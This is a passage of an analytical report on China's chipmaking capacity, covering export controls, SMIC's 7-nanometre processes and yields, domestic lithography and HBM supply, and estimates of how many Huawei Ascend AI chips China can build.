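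An older line can also make the silicon interposer, the finely wired base under the logic dies and memory in an accelerator package. *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (TrendForce, 2026) lists interposers made at 65 and 55 nanometres among the products now filling 12-inch lines. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) reports that TSMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries are pursuing the same market. SMIC has made packaging part of its strategy alongside mature nodes, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*. Interposers ease one packaging bottleneck, but a Chinese company would still need good logic dies and HBM to put on them.

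Some machines on older lines can also be used to make advanced chips. A 28-nanometre line uses immersion DUV lithography for its finest layers, and SMIC uses the same class of machine, with multiple patterning, for its advanced chips. SMIC could therefore move machines from an older line to a newer one. This would be diversion if a licence limited the machines to older nodes, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Equipment from 8-inch lines is much less useful for advanced chips because it handles smaller wafers and usually prints coarser features.

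Chinese toolmakers can also use older lines to improve their machines, because a fault there ruins cheaper wafers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's leading lithography company, says factories have processed more than 10 million wafers on its dry DUV machines, which it says were operating effectively over 92% of the time. But even reliable dry machines cannot replace ASML's best DUV models, which use immersion to print finer features.

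Revenue from the older lines also helps. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) shows $3.19 billion in cash from operations and $774 million in research spending. Engineers who run older lines learn to control contamination, maintain machines and trace defects, skills they would also need at an advanced node.

Other skills do not carry over to advanced chips. Transistors at 28 nanometres are flat, so making them gives no practice with the upright fins of advanced chips, and 28-nanometre lines need far less multiple patterning. 鉅亨網 put SMIC's yield at 28 nanometres at about 98%, while Tung described its yields on advanced nodes as low. Building more trailing-edge factories will not by itself close the remaining gap, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, placed in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and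 the leading edge.

### Export controls and state money

The controls made older nodes a safer investment. A Chinese foundry can buy many machines for a 28-nanometre line without a licence and can expect its suppliers to keep servicing them. Chinese customers also have a reason to buy from such lines, because domestic supply protects them against future restrictions. China's share of SMIC's revenue rose from 86.2% to 90.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

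The Chinese state was funding chipmaking expansion long before October 2022. Its China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. SMIC announced large 28-nanometre factories in Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2020 and 2021. By then the United States was already restricting SMIC, so these projects are not evidence of what it would have built without American pressure.

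聯合新聞網 published Tung's calculation of what the state gave SMIC directly. Subsidies came to about $2.72 billion between 2018 and 2025, which was only 5.8% of revenue but equal to 49% of operating profit. Without them, SMIC would have made an operating loss in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023. It would still have earned about $637 million in 2025, a year in which it received $473 million. (SMIC's summary accounts list a smaller figure for that year, $222.6 million, because they include only non-recurring government funding.)

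In addition to subsidies, SMIC received tax breaks worth $220 million in 2025. National and local funds also buy minority stakes in its new factories, and minority investors put in $1.92 billion that year. Because this money buys equity, adding it to the subsidies would be misleading. But SMIC's return on equity was only 3.3% in 2025, and few commercial investors would fund so many factories for that return. State money probably explains most of the scale of the expansion, while the export controls help explain why so much of it went into older nodes.

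### Glut or dependence

Foreign governments and competitors worry that China will build more trailing-edge capacity than the world needs and drive other producers out of business. In October 2024, TrendForce expected Chinese companies to add most of the new capacity in 2025 and price pressure to continue (Taipei Times, 2024). TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* also described falling prices at 28 nanometres and above, where Western foundries such as GlobalFoundries do much of their business. A subsidised company can survive a long period of low prices, and SMIC's 2023 results show how much subsidies help in a bad year.

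The market has instead tightened so far in 2026. TrendForce estimated that the 8-inch lines of the ten largest foundries were 88% full, and that prices had risen 5% to 15% in the first half of the year. TSMC and Samsung have been cutting their 8-inch capacity to focus on advanced chips, while AI servers have increased demand for power chips. The market for 12-inch wafers is looser, but prices have started to rise there too.

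This is a good reply to the claim that China has already flooded the market, but it does not settle what will happen when demand falls. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least mid-2028, though he has an interest in saying so. The factories that Chinese companies are building now will still be there when the shortage ends.

Dependence on Chinese factories remains a worry even when demand is high. As TSMC cuts its older lines and Taiwanese foundries raise prices, customers are moving orders to China, and they may end up relying on its factories without any glut or unfairly low prices.

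### Tariffs and the Nexperia dispute

The United States has responded with tariffs as well as export controls. In December 2024, the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. A year later, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) concluded that China had targeted the chip industry "for dominance", citing more than 100 national and local plans over 25 years. One set of targets was a 56% share of the international market and an 80% share of the domestic one.

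The resulting tariff adds nothing yet:

| Date | Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | 25% |
| January 2025 | 50% |
| December 2025 | 50%, plus a new tariff set at 0% |
| 23 June 2027 | 50%, plus a new rate to be announced at least 30 days earlier |

Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* explains that the zero rate avoided disturbing the trade truce with China and left President Trump free to set a different rate later. Even if he raises it, the pressure on Chinese foundries may be modest. The notice covers chips, wafers and related materials but not finished goods, so a Chinese microcontroller inside an imported washing machine escapes this tariff. SMIC also earned only 7.8% of its third-quarter revenue in the United States. TechInsights thinks attempts to block Chinese foundries or impose tariffs on them are likely to fail.

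A dispute over Nexperia in the autumn of 2025 showed that China can withhold simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 the BIS Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose technology and production.

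On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Car makers soon ran short of parts, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. A shortage of even a cheap transistor can hold up car production, because a manufacturer may need months to test and approve a substitute. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after its truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

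Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but China could cut off supplies because a plant in Dongguan packaged about 70% of the finished products. China's leverage therefore came from packaging, not from the wafer capacity that most market-share estimates measure. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the suspension of the American rule that helped start the dispute ends on 10 January 2027, so the rule could return.

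## How to judge China's progress in making advanced logic chips

SMIC has been selling 7-nanometre chips since 2022, so there is little doubt that China can make advanced logic. It is much harder to establish how good, cheap and plentiful the chips are. To judge an announced breakthrough, it helps to know the chip's measured transistor density, the share of chips that worked, how many wafers the factory can process, and whose machines it used. Most announcements cover only one of these. For example, a phone on sale in Shenzhen proves that SMIC can make the chip inside it, but SMIC could still be throwing away half the chips it makes.

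### Density and efficiency

Teardowns give the best evidence of transistor density, because the laboratory measures a chip that anyone can buy. Laboratories usually examine Huawei's phone processors. SMIC made the Kirin 9000S of late 2023 on its second 7-nanometre process, N+2, and the Kirin 9030 about two years later on its third, N+3.

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. Two of the N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. A logic cell is the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip.

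| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

With closer gates and shorter cells, N+3 fits about 22% more transistors into the same area than N+2. But TechInsights apparently saw little improvement in the transistor layers, including the gate spacing, according to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Either way, N+3 is far behind N3P, the TSMC node that Nvidia chose for its Rubin chips. N3P has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, which Epoch AI notes is twice the density of N+3.

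A dense chip can still waste power. In integer tests, Apple's low-power core did more than five times as much work per watt as the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, completing 20% more work while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. SMIC's process accounts for only part of the gap, because Apple uses a newer TSMC node and better core designs. Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5-nanometre node, is a slightly fairer comparison. Its main core is 57% faster than the Kirin's at about the same power.

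Huawei's chip improved unevenly on its predecessor. The smallest cores did 45% more integer work per unit of energy, but the middle cores did 7% less, and neither could hold its rated top speed. Ascend accelerators made on N+3 probably have a similar energy-efficiency penalty, though phone benchmarks can't show how large it is.

Huawei also advertises a kind of density that does not belong in the table. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of logic, and Huawei counts the transistors in every layer above a given area of the package. According to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone launched on 1 October 2026, uses the technique. Huawei expects LogicFolding to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre node by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner put that target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Using Huawei's way of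 counting, they calculated 460 million for AMD's MI450X accelerator in 2026.

### What multiple patterning costs

A lithography machine's wavelength and lens limit how fine a pattern it can print in one exposure:

smallest spacing = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ is lower when the foundry pushes the process harder, and it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so with k₁ at 0.28 it can print lines 80 nanometres apart. An EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print lines 33 nanometres apart with k₁ at a less demanding 0.4. The wires in N+3's middle layers are 80 to 82 nanometres apart, right at that DUV limit, but its finest wires are only 32.5 nanometres apart.

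Anything finer than the limit needs multiple patterning. The simplest version can produce lines 40 nanometres apart:

1. The DUV machine prints every second line, at a spacing of 80 nanometres, in a light-sensitive film.
2. The foundry etches those lines into a hard layer underneath and strips off the film.
3. It coats the wafer with fresh film, and the machine prints the missing lines in the gaps.
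4. A second etch adds them to the hard layer, which now carries the complete pattern.

The second exposure is the weak point because its lines can be misaligned with those from the first. Suppose the lines and the gaps between them are each meant to be 20 nanometres wide, but the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres to one side. The gaps then alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres, and the narrow ones are more likely to short-circuit.

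SMIC seems to make its finest features with the side-wall method, in which the thickness of a film sets the spacing. This avoids the misplaced second set of lines, but the walls vary too. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires of N+3 alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres wide. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the foundry needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires, and each cut has to hit the right line without damaging its neighbour.

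A layer that needs three exposures passes through the lithography machine three times, so it takes about three times as many machine-hours per wafer as a layer that needs one. It also needs extra coating, etching and inspection. An anonymous industry expert in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that working without EUV makes advanced chips several times as expensive.

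The extra steps also reduce yield, and small losses compound. If each additional exposure ruined 1% of the dies, 30 additional exposures would leave 74% intact.

Analysts disagree about how much further SMIC can go this way. In Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5-nanometre node. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more of the wiring, and they expect this step to be slower and costlier than the last. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for its Ascend 970 in late 2028. By then TSMC should have moved to a newer node and still have about twice SMIC's transistor density.

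### How defects turn into lost chips

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random:

yield = e^−(die area × defect density)

A 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is e^(−6.65 × 0.1), or about 51%, which gives 41 good dies. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 26%, or 21 good dies. Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore nearly double the output of good dies of this size without any new machines.

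The same factory would look much better if it made phone chips:

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 mm² | about 450 | 87% | 76% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 67% | 45% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 51% | 26% |

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C had two of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 64 working dies of the smaller size or 21 of the larger, so the total area of working silicon is roughly 80% greater with the smaller dies.

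Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several may land on the same die and ruin only that one. A designer can also switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

SMIC's actual yield is known only through rumour. Hindustan Times gives about 40% for advanced chips made with older lithography tools, compared with the usual 80%, citing "industry insiders". A forum post on SemiWiki, copied from a Korean report, gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Wccftech repeated a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%, but warned readers not to trust it. An analyst at TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3, but he inferred this from how tightly SMIC had packed the wires.

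These yield percentages are hard to use even if they are right, because none of them comes with a die size. A 40% yield would mean about 0.14 defects per square centimetre on the larger Ascend 910C die, which would be respectable for a process this difficult, but 0.65 on the smaller Kirin 9030, which would be very poor. Anyone who needs a yield figure for an estimate should try a wide range and see how much the result changes.

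### How many advanced wafers China can make

The most widely useful estimate of capacity comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative. The 2026 figure would be about 12% of SMIC's total capacity, measured in 12-inch wafers.

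No official count exists to compare with the 60,000, but reporting from 2026 suggests that demand still exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025. Both could be right if Huawei gets the wafers it needs and smaller designers have to wait.

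SMIC may also stop being the only supplier. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group because the government told it to. TrendForce also describes Hua Hong moving into advanced production under pressure from central and local governments. If the transfer works, estimates for SMIC alone will understate national capacity, and restrictions aimed only at SMIC will be less effective. Hua Hong's early yields could well be lower than SMIC's, though, because a licence does not give it SMIC's years of practice.

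Huawei's own factories are the largest unknown. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs a network of chip factories under other company names. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that they say Huawei created to copy foreign machines, raised $2.8 billion. According to some of the reporting they cite, the network could outproduce SMIC in 2026.

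There is little public sign that Huawei is making its own advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis still lists SMIC as the maker of the logic dies for the Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960. Huawei's large equipment orders show that it is serious, but a factory can take years to reach good yields after its machines are installed. Some of Huawei's machines may also have gone to engineers who wanted to take them apart.

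### Whose machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips mostly with foreign lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that it developed its N+3 process on equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. Its 7-nanometre lines rely on ASML's NXT:2000i-class immersion machines and a comparable Nikon model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Patel and colleagues write that the older NXT:1980 can also make 7-nanometre-class chips, and that ASML could still ship it to China in 2025, even to some SMIC sites.

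Chinese companies bought a lot of chipmaking equipment while they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Only some of these machines make advanced chips.

Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls on chipmaking tools six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to rush in years' worth of equipment. The controls have kept EUV tools from SMIC, so it has had to accept lower density and higher costs, but they have not stopped it from adding capacity at the density it can reach.

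Chinese toolmakers have done better outside lithography. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In lithography, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has the longest record but has achieved little at advanced nodes. Global Times reported that SMEE exhibited a model of its next dry DUV platform in November 2026. The Insider's expert said that SMEE had been promising a 28-nanometre machine "in half a year" for about ten years, and that its best mass-produced model was for 90 nanometres. In April, Tom's Hardware could not confirm that any factory was using SMEE's immersion machine in production.

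A newer state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, now leads the effort and has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters story from July 2026, reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. An unnamed source told Reuters that the machine needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July and that a factory was testing whether they could handle 28-nanometre production.

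Even if Aishengna meets its targets, its 25 machines would equal about 7% of the 340 already in the country. They could also pass their present tests and still be too inaccurate for the finest layers of advanced chips, because those tests use a 28-nanometre process, which tolerates much larger alignment errors than N+3 does.

### From an EUV prototype to a factory

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to Jacobs's summary of the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team included former ASML engineers and finished the machine in early 2025, using parts from older foreign machines. It fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030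 is more realistic.

The machine first needs a much stronger light source. In autumn 2026, the company Landau Flint showed a prototype source at a Shanghai trade fair, where its staff said that series production was three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). A related low-power model produces a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Each exposure would take about 17 times as long with a 15-watt source as with a 250-watt one.

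The mirrors are at least as difficult. EUV light can't pass through ordinary lenses, so the machine steers it with a series of mirrors, each of which absorbs some of it. If ten mirrors each reflect 70% of the light, less than 3% reaches the end. If each reflects 65%, only about 1.3% does, and the machine runs at about half the speed. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and a source told Reuters that China's leading optics institute was still behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

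After that, the team would have to print a whole layer, align it with the ones below, produce working chips and raise the yield. China would also have to build dozens of identical machines and keep them running day and night. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) says ASML took 18 years to get from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019. This probably overstates how long China would need, because ASML shipped its early machines well before 2019 and Chinese engineers have a working design to copy. Epoch AI still expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

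### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Stockpiled chipmaking machines need regular maintenance to stay usable. Multiple patterning uses the machines more heavily, so they wear faster, and small errors build up unless engineers regularly inspect them and replace parts, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng* explains. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still could in June 2026, even in factories known to make advanced chips.

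The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims to close this gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and push allies to adopt controls as strict as America's, including on servicing. Tom's Hardware listed five companies that the bill names for tighter restrictions: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version would give allies 150 days to comply, which the US government could extend by up to 90. If they did not comply, the United States could impose the controls on their companies itself.

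The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had also softened the part on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines. Earlier drafts would have banned it from maintaining them. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill.

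Its effect on China's advanced capacity would depend largely on how often officials approved servicing requests. A ban on new machines would slow expansion but leave the existing 340 in place. If officials also refused most servicing requests, SMIC could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but this would reduce its capacity, and Aishengna could not replace many of the stripped machines before 2028.

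A refusal could also help ASML's Chinese competitors. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times thinks the abandoned machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own technology, though he has an interest in protecting sales to China, which ASML expects to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

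## How to estimate how many AI chips China can build

SMIC can probably make several times as many Ascend dies as Huawei can turn into finished chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China can barely make, and a package to hold everything together. The scarcest part sets the limit:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of

- good logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
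- the number of packages that the packaging plants can assemble

Each count should include stocks as well as new production, because Huawei has relied heavily on stockpiled foreign parts. The whole result should be multiplied by the packaging yield, because a failed package usually wastes the good parts inside it.

Packaging capacity is probably not the tightest limit. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, since foreign companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Its model of Huawei's output includes packaging losses but no ceiling on packaging capacity, so the estimate depends mainly on logic dies and memory.

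### How HBM is made

1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies, etches thousands of tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections are called through-silicon vias.
2. The factory glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a typical human hair.
3. It tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart.
4. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, which handles traffic to and from the processor, and joins them with microscopic solder bumps.
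5. The manufacturer tests the complete stack before a packaging company places it beside the logic dies.

The vertical connections give HBM its speed. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, has 1,024 data connections that can each carry 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second.

HBM doesn't need the newest lithography, as Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* explained in 2024. The hard part is stacking the dies. Thin dies crack and warp, heat builds up inside tall stacks, and one bad layer can ruin the rest. If each of eight layers has a 96% chance of working, about 72% of stacks will work, but at 84%, only about 25% will.

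Export controls cover only some of the tools. According to Epoch AI, the United States restricts the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal, but not those that cut up the wafers or glue them to carriers. China cannot freely buy etching machines from America's Lam Research, but can buy them from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The newest stacking machines are also restricted, but Patel and colleagues think this matters less because older machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost.

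### How much HBM China has

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's main hope for producing HBM domestically. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) cited two people familiar with the company's plans, who put its HBM3E yield at about 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation.

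If the tests go well, Chinese designers could put CXMT's HBM3E in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. The 2024 article reported that CXMT was already mass-producing the much older HBM2, but more than two years later, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. An analyst at Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale" in Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

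CXMT has enough wafers. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 a month, but only a small share goes to HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which the number of wafers used for HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A new packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, is planned to handle 30,000 units a month. The units are presumably wafers, since 30,000 stacks a month would supply only 45,000 Ascend 910Cs a year.

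These year-end figures overstate the year's output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT increased production steadily, it averaged fewer than 10,000 HBM wafers a month over that period.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Its gross margin on its main business was about 85% in the first half of 2026, when ordinary memory was scarce and expensive. It could have sold every wafer it moves to HBM, at a 25% yield, as ordinary memory for a large profit. However, the government wants Chinese AI chips and may not let CXMT choose freely.

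Other domestic suppliers are much smaller. Since early 2024, XMC in Wuhan has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but production has not been confirmed. The packaging company Tongfu reportedly sampled HBM2, although it mentions only ordinary memory in its filings.

Huawei designs its own memory but doesn't say who makes it. The Ascend 950PR uses a cheap type called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses a faster one called HiZQ 2.0. In a Huawei keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) called both HBM. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because the memory modules in a purported image of the 950PR sit too far from the logic dies, and the chip has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, and CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities.

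Huawei has also designed a memory stack with 4,096 data connections, twice the number in the HBM4 standard. The design is on the draft programme of a chip conference in February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Huawei has not disclosed who manufactures the stack or its yield, so it cannot yet be counted in a production estimate.

Most of the HBM in Chinese AI chips so far has come from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies had acquired 13 million stacks by the end of December 2024, when the American ban took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month after the United States announced the ban.

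Epoch AI worked out how much of this stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

1. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, or about 166 million gigabytes.
2. Huawei had since made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128, which together contain about 97 million gigabytes.
3. With a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would have used up about 122 million gigabytes.
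4. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after packaging losses.

Epoch AI then raised the figure to 430,000 because smuggled memory had probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026.

### A worked example

Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues thought Ascend production would require. With about 80 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, SMIC would make 7.7 million good dies a year. Each 910C contains two dies, so this is enough for about 3.8 million chips before packaging losses.

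China could build far fewer chips using only its own memory. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, so Huawei could assemble 250,000 chips. At a packaging yield of 70%, 175,000 of them would work.

The wafer forecast gives a rough check on the figure of 2 million stacks. About 530 dies of 120 square millimetres fit on a wafer, enough for 66 stacks of eight dies each. If a quarter of the stacks work, 110,000 wafers a year would produce about 1.8 million working stacks. At the same yield, 7 million stacks would require about 35,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the forecast implies for chips finished in 2027. Huawei could make about 610,000 finished 910Cs with that many stacks.

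Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Chips from 2 million stacks | Chips from 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 175,000 | 610,000 |
| Logic yield of 20% instead of 40% | 175,000 | 610,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% instead of 70% | 225,000 | 790,000 |
| Twice the HBM yield from the same wafers | 350,000 | 1.2 million |
| Four stacks per chip instead of eight | 350,000 | 1.2 million |

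Chip output would be the same across a wide range of logic yields. Even with 7 million HBM stacks, logic would limit output only if SMIC's yield fell below about 9%. A rumour that SMIC has doubled its yield should therefore barely change an estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, while a similar improvement at CXMT could double the number of chips that use domestic HBM. Logic would become the limit again only if China had about 31 million stacks a year.

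The last row of the table is for the 96-gigabyte version of Huawei's 950DT, which needs only four 24-gigabyte stacks. Its peak speed is about 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.76 for a 910C. The 350,000 950DTs would therefore provide about 177,000 H100-equivalents, only a third more than half as many 910Cs (175,000) would provide.

### Why published estimates differ

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap estimates 2026 production by adding up each source of memory:

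| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, which are much faster and amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

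Patel and colleagues, writing in September 2025, expected CXMT's memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They estimated that there would be enough logic dies for more than 5 million. Their forecast nearly agrees with Epoch AI's on CXMT's memory, although it seems to conflict with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM contain about 23 million gigabytes, nearly the same amount as the 175,000 910Cs in the worked example.

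The rest of the difference comes from other memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no smuggling. They also dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for the leading language models, whereas half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use similar memory. An estimate of how many chips China can use to train large models should probably leave out most of the 950PRs, because Huawei designed them for other work.

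At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, started from assumed numbers of chips instead of parts. His December 2025 paper has two cases:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
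| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing output, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. It falls in both cases, even though Huawei's chip numbers at least double every year, because Nvidia makes more chips and each new generation is much faster.

McGuire called his high case for 2025 double the highest public estimates, but three months earlier Patel and colleagues had put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, so McGuire's "very aggressive" assumption for that year now looks about right. He didn't check whether there would be enough memory for 2 million chips in 2026.

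McGuire and Epoch AI both estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because McGuire assumed that both companies would make more chips than Epoch AI did. Still, the gap is large across the estimates. To reach a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei would have to produce about 2.6 times as much computing power as Epoch AI expects.

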